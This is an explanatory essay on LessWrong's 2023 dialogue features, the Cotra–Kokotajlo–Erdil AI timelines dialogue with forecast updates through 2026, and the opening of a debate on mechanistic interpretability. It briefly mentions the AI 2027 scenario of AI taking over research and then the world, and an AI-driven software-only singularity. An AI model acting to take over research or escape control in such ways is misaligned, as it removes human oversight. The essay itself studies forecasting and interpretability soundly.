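*Online Dialogues Party* (2023) invited everyone on LessWrong to an event in Gather.Town on Sunday 5 November, from noon to 4 p.m. Pacific time. Gather.Town is a two-dimensional map that connects people by video when they stand near each other. Guests would brainstorm topics, then choose conversations from them, and the closing session had prizes for the spookiest, most beautiful and least wrong dialogues, and for the first one published. A post about the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet, went up at 3.26 p.m. with a link to the invitation, so it probably came out of the party.

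The host had already tried this in person with ten to fifteen people, who published six dialogues, or roughly one per pair if they worked in pairs. This is the best sign that people will write dialogues when they are together, with time set aside and help choosing a topic, though people who come to such an event already want to write one. An online party also has to suit people in many time zones. Noon in California is nine in the evening in Paris, and one user asked for another party a couple of hours earlier.

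Two days after the party, Pace posted *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement* to find out what people disagreed about. Readers marked whether they agreed or disagreed with each statement and separately upvoted the ones they wanted to read about. Anyone could add a statement. A good topic for a dialogue would have many upvotes and a fairly even split. Since readers could see who had voted each way, the poll could also help them find a partner. The statements included "'Agent' is an incoherent concept" and the claim that most persistent disagreements come from different priors (beliefs held before seeing the evidence). One reader, who mildly favoured agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, used the thread to look for people who were doubtful or confused about it.

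The poll was popular, with 160 points and 131 comments listed on LessWrong's *Dialogue (format)* tag page. One reader who had felt increasingly alienated by the site's culture strongly upvoted it, but asked the team to collect all the statements before voting began, because early ones got more attention. The reader also asked the team to hide other people's votes until a reader had voted, because it was hard to ignore who had agreed with what.

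Another reader objected to the wording of a statement that effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and time, was more than 50% likely to have been bad for the world. This reader put the chance at about 52%, with wide error bars, and thought 60% would have been a better threshold. With a threshold of 50%, people at 48% and 52% have to vote on opposite sides, although they have almost nothing to argue about. It is worth asking someone who voted the other way for their probability before inviting them to a dialogue.

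### Dialogue matching

The team's most elaborate attempt, dialogue matching, came on 16 November. A developer with the username Bird Concept led the work, with Pace, Habryka and three others. In *New LessWrong feature*, Bird Concept (2023) described it as a way to find a partner and a topic and agree on a format.

A user who opened the matching page saw a list of the people whose writing they had upvoted most over the past eighteen months. The page showed how often the user had agreed or disagreed with each person, which topics that person commented on most, and which of their posts the user had read most recently. The user ticked anyone they might like to talk with. The other person saw the tick only if they had ticked the user too, though people did receive anonymous notices that somebody new was interested.

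When two people ticked each other, both received a short form asking for topic ideas and format preferences. The site then opened a dialogue for them in the shared editor, starting with a summary of their answers and suggestions for what to do next. Most of the suggested topics came from Pace's poll. At first users could match with themselves, which a developer promised to fix.

Bird Concept traced the idea to a retreat organiser, who had said that the best part of an event is usually the small hallway conversations between talks. Lightcone had designed its own venue with plenty of nooks for such conversations. A good host also introduces people who ought to meet, which takes effort and an understanding of the guests. Bird Concept wanted to see whether software could make some of these introductions for a whole website. Unlike a hallway conversation, a dialogue would leave something for others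 to read, and it might also bring out thoughts still too confused for a talk or an essay.

The team guessed that there was a "dialogue overhang", a stock of important conversations that people would have if somebody arranged them. LessWrong's records might help find these conversations. For instance, they could show which users upvote each other and comment on similar topics but have never had a conversation, or whose writing you upvote but disagree with. Dialogues with people you upvote but disagree with seem especially promising for finding cruxes, because you already think they are worth reading. If the suggestions worked, the new dialogues would provide more data for future suggestions.

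The in-person event only partly supports this guess, because people there had a host and an afternoon or evening set aside. Two people who matched got a dialogue with some suggestions already in it, but they still had to find the time.

### The 5-to-1 rule

A drawback of private ticks is that nothing happens if Ana ticks Ben but Ben never thinks of ticking Ana, even if he would have been glad to talk. The team considered making matches more likely by showing users some recently active people who had already ticked them, but showing only those people would reveal their ticks. They tentatively decided it would be acceptable if seeing a name multiplied the odds that the person had ticked the user by at most five. They had sketched some algorithms but not built the feature when they announced dialogue matching.

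Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so a 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by five gives 5 to 49, which is a chance of 5 in 54, or about 9%. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, which become 5 to 9, or about 36%. If Ana already thought there was a 50% chance that Ben had ticked her, seeing his name would raise it to 83%. The rule limits how much she learns from the page, but she can still end up fairly sure.

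One way to build it would be to give each person who has ticked Ana a 50% chance of being shown to her, and each person who hasn't a 10% chance. If two people out of a hundred have ticked her, she sees on average one of them and 9.8 of the others. About 9% of the names she sees then belong to people who ticked her, the same figure as before.

The draw must happen only once. If the page drew new names each time Ana refreshed it and Ben appeared twice running, the two updates would multiply to 25 to 1, raising a 10% chance to 74%. After enough refreshes, she could count how often each name came up. The developers anticipated this and wanted an algorithm that gave the same result however often someone reloaded the page.

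### The argument over privacy

One reader objected to how the team made such decisions. Bird Concept considered public data fair to use and said the team almost never looked at individual votes, but wanted to judge the cases in between one at a time. The reader replied that this works only if you foresee every way of using the information, and people keep finding new ones. One example was a study that identified Netflix users in a supposedly anonymous set of film ratings by comparing it with ratings on the Internet Movie Database.

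Bird Concept answered that a snooper could at worst discover who had ticked them, and that a small team had more urgent things to do than defend against this. The reader agreed on both points but did not think the decision belonged to the site's administrators, since users have private reasons that nobody else can guess. Another team member compared the problem to choosing software libraries. Any library may have security holes, so the only option is to judge case by case. The reader pointed out that a website can run without revealing private data but not without libraries.

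A user suggested an opt-in checkbox for people who did not mind if the users they ticked found out, and said they would check it themselves. A developer replied that it would be easy to build and asked others to upvote the idea if they wanted it. The checkbox would have given the team many of the extra matches it hoped for without the 5-to-1 rule.

A user then reported a leak in the version that was already running. They had received a notice that somebody new was interested, and the matching page showed exactly one person as recently active. Since the user rarely voted, the page listed everyone they had ever voted on. Either the active person had ticked them, or the interest came from a stranger they had no way of matching with. The user thought this was "way more than a 5:1 update", and added that a simple script could check the page every minute and compare new activity with the times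 of the notices.

The team replied that the notices went out only once a week, so the timing would not give anyone away, and that the page did not rank people differently for having ticked the user. The interested person might well be someone the user had hardly voted on. This deals with the script but only partly with the first complaint, because how much the notice revealed depends on how often strangers tick. If there was a 10% chance that some stranger would have set off a notice that week, the notice multiplied the odds on the active person by ten, raising a 10% suspicion to 53%. If the chance was 50%, it only doubled the odds, raising the suspicion to 18%. The user was right about the 5-to-1 limit if strangers would have caused a notice in fewer than one week in five. Either way, the notice and the activity mark were each harmless alone, but the developers had not worked out what they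 revealed together, the kind of mistake the first reader had predicted.

### Ticks without topics

Other users thought the ticks were too crude. One was happy to talk with almost anybody who brought a topic, but had nothing particular to discuss with them, and so did not want to tick anyone. Another user was in the same position. The first user proposed three levels, "not interested", "interested" and "enthusiastic", with a match only if at least one of the two people was enthusiastic.

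Someone else asked why the page started with people rather than topics. They suggested that users publicly list the topics that interested them, so that the page could sort topics by popularity and let users choose a partner within one. The Effective Altruism Forum tried something similar when it adopted dialogues the following week. *Introducing Dialogues + Donation Debate Week* set a single theme, where to donate, and offered sample invitations. One named a charity fund as the writer's best bet for global health and ended "Change my mind!" In another, the writer was sceptical of work on wild animal welfare and asked for an opponent, but warned that they might not have enough time.

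The harshest critic of dialogue matching called the secrecy a mistake. This user had never had any reason not to write to someone except the worry that a notification might annoy them, and the site sent one anyway, without a name or a reason. The user hoped that nobody interested in a dialogue with them had anything important to discuss, because the conversation probably would not happen.

Another user was too shy to approach anyone on the list. All their top matches knew far more than they did, and they assumed a message would only distract those people from useful alignment research. Many others probably saw similar well-known names, since the page listed the writers each user had upvoted most. Private ticks should have made it easier for shy users to ask, because a researcher who did not tick back would never learn who had ticked them. But users could not show with a tick that they had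 a good question, which might have persuaded the researcher to accept.

### Writing the invitation

If you already know whom you want to talk with, a private message does most of what dialogue matching was for, and it can include the topic. Ana might write to Ben: "I think a thousand drivers a day would use the bridge, and you'd oppose it even if they did. Could we take two hours on Thursday to find out what would change our minds, and publish it if we both like the result?" Ben can see what she thinks, why she chose him and how much time she wants. He can refuse, or he can correct her account of his view, which would be a good start to the conversation.

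It helps to propose a format too. The two participants in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* agreed at the start to set out their positions briefly, then question each other about likely blind spots, and finally debate and look for cruxes, with no time limit on any part. In the comments on *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, a reader sketched how a more focused conversation might go. A participant in an early dialogue then wrote that they had mostly concluded the feature "wasn't quite worth the effort", but that they liked the plan and were open to trying again.

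## Working towards a crux: the 2023 dialogue on AI timelines

In November 2023, Oliver Habryka invited three forecasters to spend three hours in the dialogue editor working out why they disagreed about when AI would transform the world. Ajeya Cotra came from Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI, and Ege Erdil from Epoch, which studies trends in AI. Each had already spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Habryka's *AI Timelines* is a useful model for similar conversations because the participants set out to find cruxes and later returned to check their predictions.

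### Two questions and three curves

Habryka started with two questions: in what year would AI be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and in what year would humanity or its descendants use 1,000 times as much energy as now? He thought both were far from perfect stand-ins for AI risk, but good enough to bring out most of the participants' differences. The jobs question was about when AI could do the work, so nobody had to guess how quickly employers would adopt it.

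All three drew probability curves for both questions before they began. On remote jobs, Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Habryka warned that the curves were rough, especially at the ends, but they showed that the three did disagree, and roughly by how much.

The participants hardly discussed energy. Erdil distrusted arguments for wild conclusions and thought this mattered most for the energy question, so they agreed to take the jobs question first and never got back to energy. Readers argued about it in the comments. One gave less than a 0.1% chance of a thousandfold increase in world energy use within 10 to 20 years, because it had never doubled in much less than 20 years. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so reaching it in a decade would take one every year. Kokotajlo replied that past growth was a poor guide to an economy designed by a million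 superintelligences commanding a whole country.

### Training compute and long tasks

Habryka then asked each participant to guess which of their own beliefs the other two would most dispute. Kokotajlo had a ready answer about Cotra but admitted that he did not yet understand Erdil's views very well.

Kokotajlo and Cotra both forecast AI with a compute-based model. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when that much will be available. It treats better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Cotra had drafted an early version of the model, and the researcher Tom Davidson had extended it to include AI speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo thought the amount needed was probably a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra did. He put less weight than she did on comparisons with the human brain and on the "horizon length hypothesis".

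According to this hypothesis, AI needs more training to get good at tasks with slow feedback. Someone balancing a broom finds out within a second whether it is working, while someone running a company may have to wait months or years. If an AI has to practise on long tasks, each training example costs far more. Kokotajlo expected that developers could do nearly all the training on short tasks and add a few long ones at the end, as a "cherry on top".

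He suggested training on 100 trillion predictions of the next moment, plus 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about twelve days) each. If a prediction counts as one second of work, each part comes to 100 trillion seconds, so adding the long tasks only doubles the total work. If all 100 trillion examples were that long, training would take a million times as much work as the short predictions alone. A forecast could therefore move by many years depending on whether this hypothesis is true.

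But Cotra answered that she now agreed with Kokotajlo on both points. She now saw a language model trained on short tasks, plus some tinkering, as the default route. Kokotajlo had been arguing against a position she had held in 2020, so compute and task length could explain much less of the gap than he had thought.

### Learning on the job

Cotra gave two other reasons for expecting a longer wait. One was that language models were bad at in-context learning, which means picking up a new skill from the text they are given, without further training. People had been impressed that GPT-3 could translate an English sentence into French after being shown a few examples. Cotra thought this showed very little, since the model had already learned both languages and only had to recognize that the task was translation. GPT-4 was better and could learn some party games from an explanation. But she thought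 it was still far below humans at in-context learning, even though it was already very good at skills such as coding.

Cotra compared this with people, whose brains evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah but can also run companies. The participants called this far-reaching transfer learning "savannah-to-boardroom" transfer. She did not think AI needed it to become transformative, because a model could rely on what it had absorbed in training and keep notes on what it learned. But she expected the weakness to cause many small problems, which developers would have to fix with larger models or more work.

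Her other reason was that language models could behave erratically when they were given strange or deliberately misleading inputs. She compared them to self-driving cars, whose vision systems had seemed good enough in all but rare cases five to ten years earlier, but had needed years of further work. Kokotajlo replied that AI agents did not have to avoid every mistake if they could notice their mistakes and recover. Cotra agreed, and said the question was whether this would take four years or longer.

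Kokotajlo said he felt that he and Cotra agreed qualitatively but disagreed quantitatively, and Cotra thought this was basically right. She gave about a 25% chance to his median scenario or something faster, and he gave 50%. She pointed out that a gap this size amounts to roughly one bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere but hard to argue about. Two people can disagree by this much without either having misunderstood anything, and listing more considerations may not help.

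### Practical obstacles

The participants used the word "schlep" for the tedious work of turning an impressive model into something useful. Cotra had expected the sort of AI products that arrived in 2023 to arrive by 2021, which made her more cautious about the next step. Kokotajlo admitted he had made the same mistake. He had assumed that if there was a fastest route to AGI, at least one company would eagerly take it. But he thought this pushed his forecast back by only a few years, and that companies could automate much of the schlep.

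He also expected AI developers to benefit from AI engineers long before most businesses did, since developers could use them without first turning them into consumer products. Habryka asked how this would help if progress came mostly from spending more on compute, since an engineer who worked ten times as fast would not produce any more chips. Kokotajlo answered that about half of progress came from better algorithms, and that his own team at OpenAI could go about ten times faster with such engineers. Cotra agreed that better algorithms could help a lot, but thought that a system that looked like an engineer at first glance would not give a full tenfold speed-up, because "10x is a lot".

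Kokotajlo would not describe the improvements in algorithms he had in mind, and he later suggested that somebody "without secrecy concerns" should sketch how a lab might build AGI. The others could see that he was optimistic about algorithms but could not examine all of his reasons. Other employees of AI companies are likely to face similar limits, so it helps to invite them to discuss a question they are free to answer in full.

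Habryka proposed another possible crux, the "compute overhang". In 2023, companies could still train much larger models by spending more on chips that already existed. After a few years they would need new factories and data centres, and progress would slow. If two people's estimates of the compute AGI needs fall just on either side of this limit, their curves of dates may be a decade apart even though they disagree only slightly about compute. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI could replace the remote jobs within the three or four years of easy growth. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not, and said his reasons were the ones they had already discussed.

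They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Hofstadter's law says that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Erdil thought the right correction was to multiply a forecast, whatever the subject. Kokotajlo replied that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of the decades-long trend in computer chip improvement to be safe. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, so he had doubled the wait and got 2027, but he saw no reason to add fifteen years.

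Habryka had also asked whether the forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Kokotajlo had assumed a delay of no more than a year. Cotra counted regulation among many things that might slow progress, and Erdil was more worried about factors he had not thought of. None of them thought this explained the gap.

Habryka judged that practical obstacles and the overhang probably explained some but not most of the difference between Cotra and Kokotajlo. They had ruled out some explanations and described the remaining disagreement more clearly, but had not found a belief that would reconcile their estimates of 4 and 13 years.

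### How far to trust a model

Erdil disagreed with the other two in a different way. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. He said that if he took the model as basically right, he would end up agreeing with Cotra about remote jobs. If it was wrong in important ways, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would expect the usual wait for a technology that people think is possible but have no concrete plan for building.

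Someone can half believe in a 13-year median and still have a median of 40 years, as the table shows. Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that the wait would be longer than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would be longer than 175. The percentages for each case are invented to fit these two probabilities as well as his 40-year median and Cotra's 13-year one.

| Years from 2023 | Chance of AI by then if the model is right | Chance if it is wrong | Combined, with 50% trust in the model | Combined, with 75% trust |
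|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 50% | 5% | 28% | 39% |
| 20 | 65% | 8% | 37% | 51% |
| 40 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 75 | 90% | 43% | 67% | 78% |
| 175 | 95% | 65% | 80% | 88% |

After 13 years, the half of Erdil's forecast in which the model is right has contributed 25 percentage points, and the half in which it is wrong has contributed almost nothing. The combined chance then rises slowly, reaching 50% only after 40 years. If Erdil raised his trust in the model from 50% to 75%, his median would fall to about 20 years, even if his estimates of when AI would arrive in each case stayed the same. The clearest crux in the dialogue was how much to trust a model that both Cotra and Erdil used, which accounted for most of the distance between them.

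Cotra argued that Erdil should put more trust in the claim that "more compute will get us there", because it covers many possibilities, from agents built on language models to simulating evolution. She also thought that forecasters who had used compute had done best in the past, and gave the example of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had made such a forecast decades earlier. Erdil had heard second-hand that Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. If it arrived in 2037, Moravec would have been wrong by a factor of about two, which did not seem "super good" to Erdil. Erdil also expected more compute to make AI more interesting even if compute alone could never produce AGI, so he thought recent progress did not strongly favour Cotra's view over his.

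Erdil's best argument was that he did not see why he should trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs, since he had missed a flaw in an argument he thought was solid. Cotra's report had used the computation performed by evolution as an upper limit on what AGI might need. Erdil later realised that this ignored a selection effect. Only planets where evolution produced intelligent life have anyone to do the calculation, so ours might have been unusually lucky. When he corrected for this, it made no real difference, but it could have.

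Kokotajlo thought that how wild a conclusion seems is a poor guide compared with models and debates, and said he was not sure how to make progress on this crux. They left the disagreement unresolved. They probably could not have settled it in an afternoon, since no single observation about AI would show how much people should distrust surprising arguments in general.

### Erdil's median world

Kokotajlo suggested that someone describe a future in which 2035 passes without AGI. Erdil described his median world instead. Over five to ten years, companies would scale up to training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ operations and then run short of supplies. AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and individual labs might earn about $30 billion a year within ten. But AI would still have bizarre gaps in its abilities, and the industry would look much like today's technology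 industry, valuable but not transforming the economy.

Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take thirty years after 2030, rather than three or three hundred. Erdil said he was essentially giving the betting odds he would accept, based on intuition, though he found it implausible that AGI would still be out of reach after three hundred more years of better hardware and software. His answer is hard to argue against, but it is more honest than inventing a precise reason, and it led the group to ask what would change his mind.

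They imagined an AI trained on many video games but never on a first-person shooter. Erdil said he would probably change his forecast substantially if it could play a shooter decently after the equivalent of an hour's practice. Cotra would also move towards Kokotajlo's forecast, but Kokotajlo did not consider this sort of transfer a crux for him.

Habryka had guessed that Cotra expected such transfer within a few years, or very likely a decade, but she leaned slightly towards no. She thought the first AI able to replace an OpenAI engineer would have its coding skills built in by training, as a grizzly bear has its instinct for catching salmon. Such an AI might be useless on the savannah and still speed up AI research enormously. So Cotra and Erdil both doubted that strong transfer was coming soon. Erdil thought its absence would keep AI from speeding up research and the economy very much,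 while Cotra thought developers could largely work around it. Either a demonstration of transfer or evidence that AI could speed up research without it would have brought their views closer.

### The scenario exercise

Near the end, Kokotajlo wrote a short six-stage story about the next three years and asked the others how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if they saw each stage happen. Stage 0 is the starting point.

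| Stage | Date in the story | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 can use a screen, mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Mid-2024 | Its developer trains it as an agent that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Early 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
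| 4 | Mid-2025 | Millions treat AI as a co-worker, and lab researchers are reportedly twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | Early 2026 | AI does basically all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Mid-2026 | Superintelligent AGI arrives | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra's updates are fairly even, because she found the whole story plausible and was mainly unsure how much extra scale and schlep each stage would need. Erdil's estimate barely changes until stage 4, when it jumps from 30% to 95%, multiplying his odds by more than forty.

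This jump surprised the others, who had expected someone with his views to be more cautious. Erdil explained that if AI did basically all the work of running a lab, AGI must already exist. Cotra had read stage 5 more narrowly, with AI doing the technical research while people managed it, and did not think such an AI could necessarily do everything else. Erdil said that on that reading he might update only slightly or not at all. If they had compared only the two figures for stage 5, they would have thought they nearly agreed.

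The figures also set an upper limit on the probability each person could have given a stage. If Erdil would give AGI a 30% chance after seeing stage 4, and gave it 6% beforehand, he cannot have given stage 4 more than a 20% chance, because 30% of anything larger would exceed 6%. The limit is 27% for Cotra and 56% for Kokotajlo. Participants can do this calculation during the exercise to check that their figures are consistent.

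Erdil complained that the stages were so vague that it would be hard to tell whether they had happened. Kokotajlo agreed but thought the exercise was still worthwhile, and wanted to write a more precise version. Habryka suggested that next time every participant should write a story and forecast how they would update on everyone else's.

Habryka summarised the discussion halfway through and again at the end. All three approved the final summary. He also put an overview at the top of the published version. The moderator who curated the dialogue liked the overview because dialogues can be hard to get through.

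### A test over dinner

Kokotajlo and Erdil kept looking for a test, and by Kokotajlo's account they found one over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who does not write code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments that he could not carry out without engineers. The test was when AI assistants could replace the engineers for most of these ideas, leaving him to design the experiments and interpret the results. He thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15. If it happened within 4 years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position, and if not, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

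This is a much better test than the scenario. It concerns one person's work, has a deadline, and comes with an agreement about who should update. It also bears on their disagreement over whether AI could do the engineering behind AI research. Its weakness is that Kokotajlo has to judge for himself whether the assistants are good enough.

The four years are not yet up, but Kokotajlo looks likely to win. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimates how long a person would need for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026, Cotra, who had joined METR, predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, that already seemed much too conservative. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours early that year. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain,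 with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the models could do nearly all the tasks in the test. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### What the participants thought later

The participants first looked back in early 2025, during LessWrong's annual review. A reviewer thought the dialogue had held up well because most of its considerations were still in dispute, but noted that AI was progressing much faster than in Erdil's median world. If past trends continued, a leading lab would reach $30 billion in revenue about three years after the dialogue, not ten. AI also seemed likely to win its Olympiad gold that year, which it did.

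Erdil lowered his median estimate from 40 years to 30. He said that revenue and mathematical reasoning had exceeded his expectations, but that progress on staying coherent over long tasks was roughly on trend. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027. He explained that the scenario had always been a thought experiment to find out how people would update, not his median prediction.

Cotra's timelines had become much shorter and were now close to the reviewer's. They were about the geometric mean of her 2023 forecast and Kokotajlo's, or roughly seven years. The main reason was that AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take a person a few hours. She had also expected an assistant that could book her flights and do simple shopping, but she was still getting almost no use out of AI herself. She told Kokotajlo that her timelines would have matched his if she had seen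 both the faster progress and such an assistant.

Kokotajlo thought the absence of assistants hardly mattered, because he had expected useful ones only a year or two before superintelligence. Cotra thought a technology on its way to transforming the world should usually become a useful product first, and Kokotajlo mostly disagreed. This disagreement was more specific than most of those they had found in 2023.

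Kokotajlo and others had also run the scenario exercise several more times, increasingly asking people to write out their own median scenarios. He went on to lead *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI taking over research and then the world. His co-author Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that a concrete story gives people who disagree something specific to point to. The story's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024, but his median had moved later by publication.

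### How much of the scenario has happened

In 2026 Kokotajlo returned to his six stages and judged that the world was roughly at stage 4, a few months behind the story. The main thing missing was an AI that learned continually from its work, though companies were updating their models about once a month. One commenter asked whether people other than programmers were trusting AI with their jobs and errands yet. Kokotajlo granted that the world was arguably still at stage 3, but thought it was closer to stage 4. Another commenter thought the dates worked well if you multiplied each wait by 1.7, which puts stage 4 in late 2026, stage 5 in the autumn of 2027 and stage 6 in the summer of 2028.

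If stage 4 had arrived, the three forecasters should have given AGI chances of 90%, 75% and 30%, unless other evidence had changed their minds. The commenter who had asked about non-programmers suspected that all three gave lower chances. Erdil could not remember how he had interpreted stage 4, but thought he must have had something more impressive in mind, because he did not give superintelligent AGI a 30% chance over the next few years. Progress had been at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he expected in 2023, and he thought it would have had to reach at least the 90th for him to go from 6% to 30%. He said his complaint about vague stages had proved right, but many of his predictions about AI had been too pessimistic about the rate of progress. His 30% figure would have been much more useful if he had spent two minutes in 2023 writing down what he took stage 4 to mean.

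In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore see the conclusion but not most of the reasons for it, as with Kokotajlo's ideas about algorithms in 2023.

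Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster research labour must become to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from both compute and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of the speed-up in labour. Labour must therefore become four to nine times as fast, or perhaps ten times, since the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

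This answers much of Habryka's question about the engineer who works ten times as fast. In 2023 Kokotajlo expected tenfold labour to make algorithms improve ten times faster, while Cotra thought the benefit would be smaller. By her 2026 figures, tenfold labour makes algorithms improve two to three times faster and roughly doubles the overall pace of progress. She was right about the size of the effect, but it arrived closer to when Kokotajlo expected. A lab whose researchers work ten times as fast is well past the doubled productivity of stage 4, but it has not reached stage 5, because people still do some of the research.

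### Where the three stand now

Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), from the group he works with, moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change in August. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, which is close to what Kokotajlo said in 2023 about remote jobs.

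Cotra did not give a new median in November. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and that METR's assessment pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo again in late November on a podcast. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. In 2023 his median for remote jobs was 2063, and full automation is, if anything, harder to achieve. His new date is close to 2036, which was Cotra's median in 2023 and roughly the date Erdil said he would accept if he trusted the compute-based model. In the invented figures above, a median of 2040 would correspond to a little over 80% trust in that model. He may have changed his estimate for other reasons, since everyone has seen three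 years of fast progress. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on much more than he had thought.

They still disagree about the "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips improve AI by many powers of ten because each advance speeds up the next. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Davidson, whose model they had argued about in 2023, thinks the recent evidence supports shorter timelines and, more weakly, such a singularity. Davidson (2026) explains in *Updates from METR report* that the crucial question is whether AI improving itself would keep accelerating if the amount of compute stayed the same.

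Kokotajlo had raised this in 2023, when he replied to Habryka that faster engineers would do little to get OpenAI more chips, but that this "won't stop a software singularity from happening". Nobody asked Erdil how likely he thought that was, and the participants moved on to the compute overhang.

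## Other alignment disagreements argued in dialogues

Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo could draw their disagreement about timelines as three curves. Most alignment disputes aren't about dates, so participants in other dialogues had to work harder to identify what they disagreed about. Some of these dialogues were debates, some were interviews, and in others someone thought through a plan with people who mostly agreed with them. The debates were best at identifying disagreements, though one interview became a good debate once the interviewee's colleagues joined in.

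### How much of a model must you explain?

In December 2023, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defended his field, mechanistic interpretability, against Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the safety lab Redwood Research. Researchers in this field try to reverse-engineer neural networks by matching small parts, such as single neurons, to steps in an algorithm that people can follow, and working upwards from there. Habryka moderated the dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Both sides began by saying they hoped to find cruxes and research projects that would test them.

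Nanda agreed that the field had not yet produced anything useful outside itself, but argued that language models could have been entirely incomprehensible, and researchers kept finding parts they could understand. One example is the induction head, a component that detects when a word has appeared before and predicts whatever followed it last time. Nanda also thought an incomplete explanation could be useful, since the gist of how a model does something may be enough.

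One of the sceptics replied that induction heads do not exist, at least if the name means components well explained by saying that they do induction. By his favourite measure, that explanation might cover less than 1% of what is going on. Nanda asked whether replacing the head with Python code that did strict induction would recover only 1% of the performance lost by removing the head. The sceptic said it would recover more, perhaps 10–20%.

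The argument came to centre on the measure Nanda had described. To score an explanation of part of a model, you first replace that part's output with its average and see how much worse the model predicts text. Then you substitute the explanation for the part. If the model's error is L₀ when intact, L₁ with the part knocked out and L₂ with the explanation in its place, the explanation recovers (L₁ − L₂)/(L₁ − L₀) of the lost performance. Nanda's best example was a component of GPT-2 Small, a small 2019 model, that seemed to stop the model from copying earlier words when it shouldn't. Researchers he had mentored could recover 77% of the component's performance, or 30–40% with a more specific explanation.

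The sceptics explained that 77% is much worse than it sounds because most of what a language model gets right is easy. GPT-2 Small already covers most of the distance from a knocked-out model to GPT-4. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than about 98% would perform no better than GPT-3.5. To use invented figures, if a crude baseline had an error of 7.0, GPT-3.5 had 2.1 and GPT-4 had 2.0, recovering 98% of the five-point gap between the baseline and GPT-4 would give an error of 2.1, the same as GPT-3.5. The unexplained 2% could include everything GPT-4 can do that GPT-3.5 can't, including anything dangerous.

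Nanda called this a compelling point. He said he would be notably less optimistic about his field if it had to explain 99% of performance, because he thought models were big stacks of boring heuristics that interact in messy ways. But he did not accept that it had to. He thought much of the difference that matters for safety lay in a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong, so researchers could concentrate on those.

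Nanda also suggested that the mess might come from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and that better tools might untangle it. One of the sceptics replied that this was a coherent reason for hope, but a different one. Nanda would have to argue for it directly, and could no longer cite the current results as encouraging.

The sceptics suggested a test, which was to find a task that large models do far better than small ones and explain enough of a large model to close 80% of the gap. Shlegeris told Nanda that he expected him to fail, but that one of Nanda's favourite accounts of how the field could help seemed to depend on success. Nanda was not very optimistic either.

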